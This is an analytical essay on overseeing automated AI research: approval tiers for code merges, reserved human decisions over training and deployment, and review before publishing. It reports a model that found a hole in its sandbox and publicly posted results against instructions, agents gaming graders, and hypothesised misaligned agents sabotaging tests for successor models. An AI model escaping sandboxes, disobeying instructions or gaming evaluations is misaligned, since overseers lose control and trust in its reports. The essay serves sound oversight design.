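Outsiders have no standard way to learn how much compute agents can use on their own authority. Pistillo and colleagues propose that AI companies report how much compute agents can allocate to experiments at their own discretion, and what access agents have to training runs and to the tests used to evaluate models. The disclosures would cover single agents and groups of agents that can coordinate. Companies would give them to the government, publish them in safety reports, or both.

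Proponents of measuring agents' compute use argue that compute limits what agents could do if they began to pursue research directions of their own. An agent with more compute can run more and larger experiments and start more helpers. They contrast this measure with familiar ones such as the share of code that agents write, which has little room left to rise. They would read the compute figure alongside the automation level of the work, since an agent that uses a lot of compute to make code run faster has less influence over future models than one that decides how to train them.

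The proposal doesn't define "discretion" precisely. In the April study, people chose the question and the agents chose every run, so a company could report the agents' discretionary compute as $18,000 or as nothing. It would be clearer to count all compute that agents can commit without a person approving the specific run, and to list separately any compute they can spend on questions they chose themselves.

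Reported figures would also need checking. METR's outside assessment of Anthropic was going to verify how much compute the company devoted to safety, but Pistillo and colleagues report that this part was dropped midway. The $1.25 run that removes a model's refusals would barely change a total in processor-hours, so information about access matters as much as the amount.

Companies should report what agents are permitted to spend as well as what they spend. In the example of the 200 agents, the eight project limits would together allow $96,000 a week, even if the agents normally used a tenth of that. Adding the group limit would reduce the permitted amount to $20,000 a week. A report of actual spending would not show that change until the agents tried to spend more than $20,000 in a week.

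## Merging code into shared libraries

An agent usually writes code on a branch, a separate copy of the codebase where its changes affect nobody else. Merging adds those changes to the main copy, which other people's jobs load when they start. The agent normally asks to merge by opening a pull request, a proposal that lists every added and deleted line.

Faults in shared research code are easy to miss because they often don't cause a crash. A data loader may drop documents, or a grader (the code that marks a model's answers right or wrong) may misread an answer, and the job still finishes and prints a plausible number.

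### From a merged fault to a wrong conclusion

Suppose an agent notices that the shared arithmetic grader marks "1,250" wrong when the answer key has "1250". It rewrites the function that finds the final answer and, to save time, makes it read only the first 300 words of each response. The existing tests all use short responses, so they pass. A reviewer sees a sensible fix for commas and approves the change.

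Two weeks later, a team uses the grader to test the duplicate filter from the earlier example. Each model answers 1,000 questions.

| Training data | Correct answers | Correct answers given after word 300 | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 620 | 10 | 61% |
| Filtered | 660 | 90 | 57% |

The filter improves accuracy by four percentage points, but the team measures a four-point fall because the model trained on filtered data writes longer explanations. Repeating the experiment doesn't expose the error because it uses the same grader. The team abandons the filter and publishes a post saying that removing near-duplicates harms arithmetic. Anyone can revert the function in a minute, but other laboratories may already have acted on the post.

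The conclusion is wrong because the fault affects the two models unequally. If each had lost 50 answers, the comparison would still have been right. Uneven errors have also occurred in published research, such as METR's estimates of models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that it completes half the time. In March, METR (2026) described a recently corrected mistake in regularization, a penalty that restrains a fitted statistical model. The correction lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier models' less, so the mistake had made progress look faster than it was. An error of that size is hard to spot from the results alone because the estimates are so uncertain. In January, METR (2026) had given Claude Opus 4.5 an upper confidence bound 2.3 times its estimate.

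### How a change reaches everyone

Most software companies already have machinery for catching bad merges. At Meta, as Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe, a change typically goes through peer review, automated tests and a staged rollout, and engineers then watch the logs in case they need to undo it. For the grader, the full sequence would be:

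1. The code platform runs automated tests and blocks the merge if any fail.
2. The platform looks up the code owners, the people or teams that a file in the repository lists as responsible for each part of the code. It asks the grader's owners for a review.
3. The platform refuses to merge until the required reviewers approve. If the agent edits the code after that, the approval should lapse.
4. One team uses the new version before everyone else does.
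5. If something goes wrong, an engineer rolls the library back to the previous version.

The last two steps need adapting for research. A staged rollout works well for a website because a bad change soon produces errors or complaints, whereas the first team to use a faulty grader would probably believe its scores. Running the old and new graders on thousands of saved responses and checking every mark that changes is more useful. A fix for commas should only turn wrong marks into right ones, so even one right mark turned wrong would have exposed the 300-word limit. Since rollback doesn't correct existing results, teams should also record which version of the library produced each result, so they can find and rescore everything the fault affected.

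Agents also create a gap in the reviewer rule. Platforms commonly stop authors from approving their own pull requests, but if an agent has its own account, the researcher who asked for the change can approve it as though she were an independent reviewer. Her approval may be enough for a plotting tool, but it isn't enough for the grader that will score her own project.

### Tiers by what the file affects

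Code owners already tie approval to particular files, so a laboratory can set approval tiers the same way. One possible scheme is:

| What the change affects | Approval tier | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own branch | Act alone | Nobody else's work uses it |
| Documentation, plotting tools and additional tests | Act and report | Mistakes are usually visible and easy to revert |
| Data loaders, filters and training code | One person approves first | A fault can alter many models without causing an error |
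| Existing tests | One person approves first | Weakening a test lets later faults through |
| Graders, metrics and other evaluation code | An independent body approves first | The code decides whose work succeeded, and the team that wants a good score shouldn't control it |
| Monitoring of agents | An independent body approves first | A fault can hide the evidence of other faults |
| Permission settings, code owners and merge rules | An independent body approves first | One edit can remove the approval requirement for everything else |

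Evaluation code is near the top partly because agents have a record of raising scores without solving the problem, as Wen and colleagues saw in their weak-to-strong experiments. But someone could have written the grader with the 300-word limit without any bad intent, and it would have misled an honest team just as badly.

The independent body could be a few people from other teams who know the evaluation code and take turns reviewing changes, rather than a committee that meets once a month. Two of them would have to approve each change. Reverting to the last approved version could require only a report, since people have already agreed to that version.

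File names alone don't reliably show what a change affects. If the grader calls a general text-cleaning function, an agent can change every mark by editing that function, without touching the grader's file. The merge software should therefore trace which files depend on the edited one and apply the strictest tier it finds. This will sometimes send a trivial edit to the top tier. If that happens often, the evaluation team can keep its own copy of the function.

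### More code than people can read

Claude's share of the code that Anthropic merges had passed 90% by November 2026. It was more than 80% in May, up from low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. These figures depend on what counts as written by AI and which code is included in the total. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed an earlier 90% claim, made about seven months after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would reach that level in three to six months.

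The total amount of code matters more to reviewers than the share written by AI. Anthropic says its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality, but reviewers have to read the code either way.

The most detailed evidence on how well code review keeps up with AI coding tools comes from a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests there from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company did not cap use of its AI coding tools.

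Developers chose when to start using AI, and early adopters were already more productive than their colleagues. He et al. therefore compared the change in each developer's monthly output after adoption with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. This isolates the effect of AI only if both groups' output would otherwise have followed the same trend.

Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. The main estimate of AI's effect is smaller, a 1.46-fold increase. Two stricter methods gave average increases of about 14% and 18% after adoption, neither significant at the 5% level, so the size of the effect remains quite uncertain.

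The company's total pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and AI reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. Human reviewers left written comments on 21%, down from 39%. Late in the period, the company began approving some changes automatically.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%. They call this essentially flat, but the share left unmerged rose from 9% to 15%.

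Revert counts are weak evidence for a research library because they include only faults that someone noticed. The faulty grader would have counted as a successful merge for as long as people believed its scores. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and maintenance problems, and describe the company as a near-best case for AI adoption.

### The case against heavy approval

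Requiring more approvals may not prevent more failures. DORA, a research programme on software delivery, reported in 2019 that approval by outside boards or senior managers was associated with slower delivery. It found no evidence that formal outside review was associated with fewer failed changes. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* reports that organisations using formal external approval were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers.

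DORA's explanation is that people far from the work may not understand a change, and that delay leads teams to release larger, riskier batches. It recommends peer review when code is checked in, supported by automated tests, with extra scrutiny for high-risk changes. But DORA also notes that organisations often add approvals after failures, so some of the slow organisations may have had boards because their software was already unreliable.

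The batch-size argument probably applies even more strongly to agents. If an agent finishes ten changes a day and a board meets weekly, the board faces seventy at once, and later changes may build on an early one that it rejects. AI reviewers also struggle with large batches. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) found in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* that review agents were significantly less likely to detect a known bug in a larger change, or one that mixed several kinds of file. A laboratory should therefore ask its agents for small, single-purpose pull requests. Splitting work this way doesn't evade file-based tiers, because each piece keeps the tier of whatever it affects.

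The rest of DORA's finding transfers less well. Its preferred alternative relies on peers who have time to read the code, and He and colleagues describe a company where peers increasingly lacked that time. DORA also studied software services, where a failed change tends to cause an outage or a visible defect. Teams can approve such changes lightly because they quickly find out when they were wrong. A grader that favours short answers causes no outage or visible defect, so a laboratory could have very few failed changes and still often reach wrong conclusions.

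DORA's evidence is a good reason not to require board approval for changes to plotting tools or for routine refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). It is weak evidence about graders, for which no comparable study seems to exist. It does support choosing independent approvers who know the evaluation code well, since approval by people who don't understand the change adds little besides delay.

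### Letting software merge low-risk changes

Meta now merges many changes that no person has reviewed. Adams and colleagues report that the company's RADAR system had reviewed over 535,000 changes and merged over 331,000 of them. Most changes written by AI must pass three layers. Fixed rules exclude certain code, such as anything subject to US financial-reporting law. A statistical model then scores the risk that the change will cause a production incident. Finally, a language model reviews the code and must rate its confidence that every part is safe at 8 out of 10 or higher. Approved changes wait for a set period, during which a person can still reject them, which makes this a form of "act and report".

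The system also considers the track record of each runbook, a preset instruction for one kind of AI-written change. A runbook qualifies only if it has caused no incidents in the previous 60 days and people have rarely rejected or reverted its changes. Each runbook has a daily cap. Adams and colleagues exclude runbooks with words such as "test" in their names, to keep people involved in changes to test infrastructure.

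Changes that went through RADAR had a third of the revert rate and a fiftieth of the incident rate of other changes. But RADAR selects the safest changes, so these ratios would look good even if the AI reviewer added nothing, and Adams and colleagues say the comparison isn't causal. Median review time was 35% lower. Adams and colleagues also claim that the median time to close a change fell by over 330%, which is impossible as stated because a duration can't fall by more than 100%.

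Yang and colleagues tested AI reviewers more directly. They collected 1,000 past changes to open-source projects, each containing a bug that people later confirmed, and asked agents to review them without mentioning the bugs. The best agent, using Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in its top five comments 71.9% of the time, at about $3 per review. Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, reached 47.7%. On another 800 changes from a large company's private code, detection fell by up to 25.5%, partly because more of those bugs required knowledge of the project.

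People and the best agent together would catch an estimated 82.1% of the bugs in the collection, but nobody tested them working together. Human reviewers had caught about half of the bugs before the merge, so the estimate automatically counts that half as caught, then adds the 64.2% of the other half that the agent found. The collection also includes only bugs that someone eventually discovered, so it leaves out the silent faults that matter most in research code.

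Several of the agents' weaknesses would matter for the grader. They were worse at reviewing bug fixes than other changes, and the comma edit was a bug fix. They sometimes trusted misleading descriptions of a change. They also rarely ran the code, although running the new grader on saved responses would have been the easiest way to find the fault. Even the best agent ran code in under 10% of its steps. Anthropic gives a lower figure, estimating that an automated Claude review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

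These results justify automated merging for the "act and report" rows of the table if it uses Meta's delay, caps and track-record rule, but not for graders or permission settings. Even PostHog, which is enthusiastic about self-driving software development, has its approval agent send any change containing certain keywords to a person.

A research laboratory would also have trouble copying Meta's risk model, which learns to predict production incidents. Faulty graders cause few such incidents, so the laboratory would have little data to train it on. Yang and colleagues recommend that developers build a benchmark from their own repositories. A laboratory could add to its benchmark by planting faults, such as the 300-word limit, in copies of its evaluation code and counting how many the reviewer finds. It should repeat the test whenever it changes the reviewing model, because some upgraded models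 caught more bugs overall but missed bugs that the older model had caught.

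## Starting training runs and deploying models internally

Unlike a faulty grader, which leads people to misjudge a model, a faulty training run changes the model itself. If the laboratory then uses that model as its research agent, the model will write later graders, review other agents' code and help train its successor. The person who approves a training run may therefore also be choosing the model that will make thousands of later decisions.

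### Three kinds of run

A small research run trains a model that the team will measure and throw away, like the half-hour runs in the study by Chen and colleagues. Agents can launch these runs on their own within an approved budget, unless a run involves something hazardous.

A run that continues training a frontier model starts from one of the company's most capable models, and other teams will build on the result. It often uses reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training software makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. At the earlier illustrative price of $2.50 per processor-hour, running 20,000 processors for 30 days costs $36 million. The model may run code and use tools during RL, so it can do harm before anyone decides to deploy it. For this reason, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) recommends training frontier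 models with no live internet access.

A training run that will produce a research agent may be technically identical to one that won't, differing only in the job the laboratory has in mind for the model. Suppose a laboratory switches its 200 agents to a new model. The permissions stay the same, but a different model now makes the decisions they cover. The old model was allowed to launch experiments alone and approve low-risk merges because of its record, and the new model has no record. If it tends to favour methods that make agents harder to monitor, it can act on that tendency in thousands of small choices. By the time the laboratory trains the next model, these agents will have filtered the training data, written the tests and drafted the summary that the approver reads.

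Pistillo and colleagues call the worst version of this a misalignment cycle. A misaligned agent, meaning one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, influences its successor's training and sabotages the tests that might reveal the problem, so each generation passes the fault to a more capable one. They describe this as a possibility, not something that has been observed. An unintentional mistake could spread the same way. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic told investors in October 2026 that models could replicate flaws in later models, which would be "difficult to detect or remediate".

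Starting a run and employing its product should therefore be separate decisions, even when everyone expects the second to follow.

### OpenAI's staged reviews

OpenAI develops and deploys models in three stages. In research, staff train, test and use the model in sandboxes. In internal deployment, employees use it for practical work. In external deployment, people outside the company get access. A model needs a safety review to advance to the next stage. Sandboxes and monitoring provide most of the protection during research, and OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment as its access widens. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of the policy, employees can give an internally deployed model access to more of the internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure.

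These stages don't quite match the three kinds of run. OpenAI's research stage includes using models as well as training them, and the company has teams of its strongest models attack its sandboxes to find weaknesses. A model can therefore do useful research before it passes the review for internal deployment. If a laboratory let such a model filter its successor's training data, the model would influence the successor without leaving the sandbox. The review should depend on what the model's work is used for, as well as where the model runs.

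OpenAI is vague about who takes part in these reviews. It writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, is clearer about roles. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects them, and the board committee oversees those decisions. This arrangement is closer to "one person approves first", with expert advice beforehand and board oversight, than to the top approval tier. The advisory group isn't an independent body in that tier's sense, because leadership can overrule it and work can start without its agreement.

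OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds. Models with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm and need safeguards before deployment. Models with Critical capability could create new routes to severe harm and also need safeguards during development. AI self-improvement is one of three tracked categories, alongside cybersecurity and biological and chemical capabilities. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that OpenAI had designated Astra Critical on cybersecurity grounds. Astra was the first model to receive that designation, and so the first to trigger the requirement for safeguards during development. OpenAI had already said in August that it would rewrite the framework, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

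OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal duties in California and the European Union, requires OpenAI to write down why it accepts a model's remaining risks, including the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would stop holding. If the risks are acceptable, the model "may be approved for continued development and internal use", but that sentence doesn't specify who approves it. The framework covers internal deployment only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight.

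### Safety cases before training continues

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The method comes from safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applied it to developing AI systems as well as deploying them, mainly with internal deployment in mind.

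OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28, 2026) proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier RL run continues. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" because new capabilities emerge at each level, making it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases.

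The Indian Express describes the guidelines for what such a case should cover. Developers should avoid rewarding models for exploiting faults in their tasks, and set thresholds that block training if models recognise too often that they are being tested. Graders shouldn't see a model's step-by-step reasoning, because a model that tries to please them may learn to hide its intentions. Developers should also attack their own sandboxes using saved versions of the model in training, keep agents' transcripts in storage that nobody can rewrite, and have monitors that can pause a run automatically.

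A safety case has to connect a list of good practices to a claim. Suppose a laboratory wants to continue an RL run for two weeks and claims that the model won't act outside the cluster. Its evidence is that a saved version of the model failed to escape the sandbox, monitors caught 95% of planted misconduct, and the model exploits task faults no more often than it did a week ago. A reviewer might object that the escape test used today's model, while two more weeks of training will produce a stronger one. The approval could then require a pause and a new escape test whenever the model's hacking scores rise by a set amount, a condition that a reviewer using only a checklist would probably have left out.

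In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned frontier RL run on hold while it trained and evaluated models on a smaller scale (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, 2026). Waiting had option value because the smaller runs could produce information relevant to the large one.

The September guidelines cover only RL training. A case for finishing a training run therefore can't justify deploying the resulting model, which will have wider access and do different work.

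### Anthropic's policy and its share filing

Pistillo and colleagues find that senior staff, including Responsible Scaling Officers, still make the consequential approvals. They cite an OpenAI document and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages severe risks as its models improve. The current version of the policy, 3.4, took effect on July 8, 2026.

An earlier version sent high-risk cases to Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of company policies from 2025. The Trust seems to be a candidate for an independent body, but in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi reads the October filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust, and considers the Trust better suited to corporate governance than to AI safety.

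On November 2, Anthropic amended that filing, which registers its shares for sale to the public. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic said in the amendment that it may soon meet the Responsible Scaling Policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Anthropic also said it is considering requiring "human review and approval of certain decisions" as agents take on more of its research, but it hasn't said which decisions.

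This is weaker than a promise, because companies use these filings to warn investors about anything that might go wrong, and a company that is "considering" a rule can drop it without breaking a commitment. Still, Anthropic has a reason to consider one, since it warned in October that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", as quoted in KSAT's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026).

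### Candidate lists

A reserved decision is one that an organisation commits to leaving with people, however capable its agents become. The fact that people make a decision today doesn't show that it is reserved, since they may be making it only because agents aren't yet good enough. Pistillo and colleagues find it unclear which decisions the companies would reserve for people, and cite RAND's October 2026 paper on recursive self-improvement and automated AI research, which makes the same point.

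They suggest that policymakers draw up a common list, and offer these candidates:

- approving a costly pre-training run, which is the first and longest stage of training
- scaling up experiments
- deploying a model internally or externally
- weakening oversight of AI agents
- using a particular checkpoint as the basis for further development
- approving, delaying or pausing development or deployment on safety grounds
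- retiring or replacing models
- shutting down agents or training runs.

The checkpoint entry is valuable because it covers a decision that a budget limit wouldn't catch. Copying a saved model into a new project costs almost nothing, but everything trained from it may inherit its faults. The oversight entry is also useful, because Epoch AI's list of research tasks includes choosing experiments and committing large amounts of compute but omits safety decisions such as whether to relax the monitoring of agents.

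Requiring human approval for every scale-up or every shutdown would be too broad. Agents scale up experiments all day, and an approved budget can cover most of that. Reserving shutdowns for people would be dangerous if it made a monitor wait for a signature before stopping a runaway job. OpenAI's guidelines call for automatic pauses, and IT之家 reports that the company's "Control Room" can halt a research workload's output within 35 seconds of a stop instruction.

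RAND's paper, as Pistillo and colleagues describe it, treats an agent's autonomy level as one factor in how much oversight the agent needs. That makes sense for everyday research, where a well-tested agent might earn a larger budget. But an agent can't earn the authority to make reserved decisions through good performance, and this restriction needs a stronger justification than ordinary caution.

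### The argument for reserving decisions

The justification has three premises:

1. A wrong decision of this kind would be severe and hard to reverse.
2. Nobody can yet verify that the agents are aligned.
3. A person's judgement adds an independent check.

If all three hold, people should make these decisions. The argument also assumes that the check is worth the delay it causes.

**Severity and reversibility.** The first premise fits internal deployment better than training. If a run stays contained and produces a bad model, the laboratory can delete the model and lose only the compute, a large but known loss of $36 million. Undoing a month of work by a bad research agent is much harder. Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026, by the figures given earlier, which is too many to recheck. If the agents had also helped to train a new model, the company would have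 to decide whether to trust that model too.

A training run can cause severe harm if it doesn't stay contained, as incidents in 2026 showed. The decision to start a frontier run therefore depends mainly on how well the run is contained, while the decision to deploy the model depends on how much people can trust it.

**Verifying alignment.** OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* accepts the second premise. Developers can't test a model in every situation, so they test it in a limited number and hope the results carry over. Models may also recognise a test and behave differently. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic experiment in which standard alignment tests failed to distinguish ordinary models from one that researchers had trained to be misaligned.

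Tests can still help a laboratory choose between two models, even if they can't certify either one. OpenAI found that models which often reason about whether they are being tested respected warnings *more* often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores also tended to behave better in real use.

Nobody can verify the motives of people or AI models, but a misaligned model can be copied. Barings trusted Nick Leeson and Société Générale trusted Jérôme Kerviel, but each was only one dishonest trader, whereas a laboratory that deploys a misaligned model may have 30,000 copies of it at work within hours. The laboratory can also ask people outside the company to approve a decision, and they are unlikely to have the same faults as its staff.

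The argument for keeping a decision from agents lasts only until people can reliably verify the agents' alignment. Until then, it applies however capable the agents become, since a capable agent may still be misaligned. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports a different reason from Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. They argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand, and that society should decide how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Anyone who accepts this has grounds for reserving some decisions for people permanently, based on who has the right to choose rather than who makes fewer mistakes.

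**What a person adds.** People may add very little. They often approve what agents recommend, and a research plan may be too complicated for them to judge. Even so, a fairly poor reviewer can be valuable if the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the agent's. The earlier formula for two equally good reviewers extends to an agent that misses a share *p* of serious faults and a person who misses a share *q*. With a correlation of *ρ*, the share that both miss is

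*pq* + *ρ*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*))

If the agent misses 10% of faults, the person misses 30% and their misses are independent, 3% of faults get past both. In the earlier example, a second copy of the agent that also missed 10%, with a correlation of 0.5, left 5.5%. The person is three times as likely as the copy to miss a fault but still gives better protection. Now suppose the person reads only the agent's summary, which raises the correlation between their misses to 0.5 as well. Then 9.9% of faults get past both, so the person catches almost nothing that the agent missed. These numbers are illustrative, but they show that the third premise is conditional, because a signature adds a check only if the person has evidence that didn't come through the agent.

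Outside assessors could supply some of that evidence. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest RL run, and that assessors can see model checkpoints, source code and training data where an evaluation needs them. The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of firms but objects that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged. Apollo's six-person team will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from them, but not to remove findings just because they are unfavourable. Apollo is now doing the kind of outside examination that its researchers urge governments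 to require. The assessors report what they find, but someone at OpenAI still has to act on it.

OpenAI says that pausing training put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it paused without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. Anthropic delayed pre-training of new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to safety incidents. But according to thezvi, Anthropic also told investors that it won't slow down alone, and that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.

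Most of these delays and expenses come from meeting a safety standard rather than waiting for a person to sign. OpenAI's stricter requirements took substantial engineering work, and its expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, told reporters that staff couldn't proceed with their workloads until the training runs met the requirements. An automated approver that applied the same requirements would have delayed them just as long.

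Requiring a signature can add little delay if the list of reserved decisions is short. Suppose a laboratory produces a new model every 60 days, and each reserved decision holds up the work for two days. Three decisions add six days, or a tenth of the cycle. Fifteen add 30 days, and managers will soon look for ways around the approvals. Reviewers can save more time by studying the evidence while the final small-scale tests are still running.

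Common standards would reduce the disadvantage to a careful company. OpenAI has proposed shared capability limits, and companies would show that they have adequate safeguards before a model passes each one. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories, and the proposal leaves open how the limits would be enforced. Since companies may never agree on common standards, a laboratory shouldn't make its own list depend on them.

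Delay also slows safety research, which needs capable models to study and agents to do the work. When OpenAI restricted its research clusters, it moved safety and alignment work to the new secure environments first. This was sensible because it gave that work priority without lowering the standard. Exempting everything labelled "safety" from that standard would be a mistake. A run that teaches a model to evade monitors may be excellent safety research, but it needs strong containment because of what the model learns.

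As with shared code, going back to the last approved version shouldn't have to wait for approval. If the current research agent turns out to be faulty, the laboratory should be able to return to its predecessor or stop the work immediately, then ask permission for anything new.

### What a reserved list should contain

By this argument, a decision belongs on the list if the right answer depends on trusting a model further than tests can justify, and if a mistake would either be severe and hard to undo or make other mistakes harder to detect. The list below is one way to apply these criteria.

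| Reserved decision | Approval tier | Evidence the approver needs |
|---|---|---|
| Starting or resuming a run that continues a frontier model | One person approves first | A safety case for containment, with conditions that stop the run |
| Choosing the checkpoint from which to develop the next model | One person approves first | Tests that the model and its copies didn't write or grade |
| Employing a new model as a research agent, or widening its access | An independent body approves first | Results from a trial on limited work, and a working route back to the previous agent |
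| Letting a model grade, review or monitor other models | An independent body approves first | The share of planted faults it misses |
| Weakening monitoring, containment or an approval rule | An independent body approves first | The reason, the systems affected and an end date |
| Restarting work after a safety stop | One person from outside the team approves first | The cause of the stop, checked against logs the agent can't edit |
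| Releasing a model outside the company | An independent body approves first | A separate safety case for the users and access it will have |
| Removing anything from this list | An independent body approves first | Evidence that the reason for reserving it no longer applies |

Starting a frontier training run needs only one named person's approval because a contained run can be abandoned. Deploying the model internally requires the stricter approval tier. If the evidence of containment is poor, the named person should refuse the run rather than rely on the deployment review to catch the problem.

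Each approval should cover one version of a model and one set of permissions. When the laboratory replaces the model, the new one should start with the permissions of an untested agent, even if it has the same name and scores better on every benchmark. Otherwise, in the earlier example, the new model would receive the authority of all 200 agents in Monday's switch without anyone deciding to grant it.

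Emergency stops should stay off the list so that any employee or monitor can pause a run. Small research runs and ordinary scaling within a budget should also stay off it, because every routine item leaves the approvers less time for the decisions in the table.

The laboratory should also write down what evidence would justify removing each entry. Most entries should stay until there is a method, independently tested by outsiders, that reliably identifies deliberately misaligned models, including models that know about the method. A higher success rate wouldn't be enough to remove these entries.

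## Releasing findings outside the organisation

Release means letting information reach anyone the organisation can't hold to secrecy, whether through a journal, a code repository or a call with reporters. The organisation can switch off a faulty research agent, but it can't undo a release once outsiders have read the finding. In 2026 one of OpenAI's models released a finding against instructions, and the company could not take it back.

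OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work unattended for very long periods. OpenAI was testing it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a better schedule for lowering the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes a model. OpenAI had told it to post results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions were to submit them publicly on GitHub. The model followed the contest's instructions. It spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, then opened a public pull request describing the schedule, called PowerCool.

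OpenAI closed the request quickly, but other entrants had already read it, and six later record-breaking submissions cited it. One of those came from another AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, which the company Prime Intellect was testing on the same contest. The model found the request and used its idea.

### Four questions for a reviewer

PowerCool evidently worked, since other people set records with it, and a learning-rate schedule isn't dangerous to publish. A reviewer who checked only the quality of the finding would have approved its release, but OpenAI hadn't agreed to publish it. Review before publication therefore has to cover four separate questions, which different people are competent to answer.

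| Question | Who can answer it | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Is the finding correct? | A specialist who took no part in the work | The data, code and full argument, not just the agent's summary |
| Is it dangerous? | Someone who knows how an attacker would use it, and someone who would have to defend against it | The method in enough detail to judge whether a stranger could repeat it |
| Does it credit others fairly? | Someone who knows the field's literature, and any group whose unpublished work the agent may have seen | A record of what the agent read |
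| May the organisation disclose it? | Whoever owns the data, code or secret involved, with legal advice | The contracts, and the instructions the agent received |

The project's leader can help with all four but shouldn't settle any of them alone, because she usually gains most from publishing. They also need reviewers with different expertise, such as a mathematician to check a proof and a lawyer to check what a contract forbids.

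### Correctness and the 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI put 722 mathematical manuscripts on GitHub, most of them written by a model it hadn't released. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 families of related work. Most of the manuscripts came from one fixed procedure and took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing each.

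OpenAI also released versions of many proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. About 42% of the main results had a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), or about 156 of 372 if each family has one main result. OpenAI warned that the proofs without a Lean version might contain errors.

The day after releasing a collection of AI-generated mathematics papers, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had broken an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It revised another 14. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) notes that the withdrawn manuscripts were among those without Lean proofs. Accounts differ on who found the mistake. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI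 publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems. If outside experts found the mistake within a day, OpenAI could probably have caught it by asking a few of them to check the manuscripts before release.

Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement written in its code, but a person still has to check that this statement matches the paper's. Suppose a paper claims that every object with properties A and B is stable, and the Lean version defines A and B so that nothing can have both. Lean will accept the proof, because a claim about no objects is trivially true. A milder mismatch affected OpenAI's earlier proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code didn't correspond to the argument in the paper, according to Hindustan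 Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code does contain a valid solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

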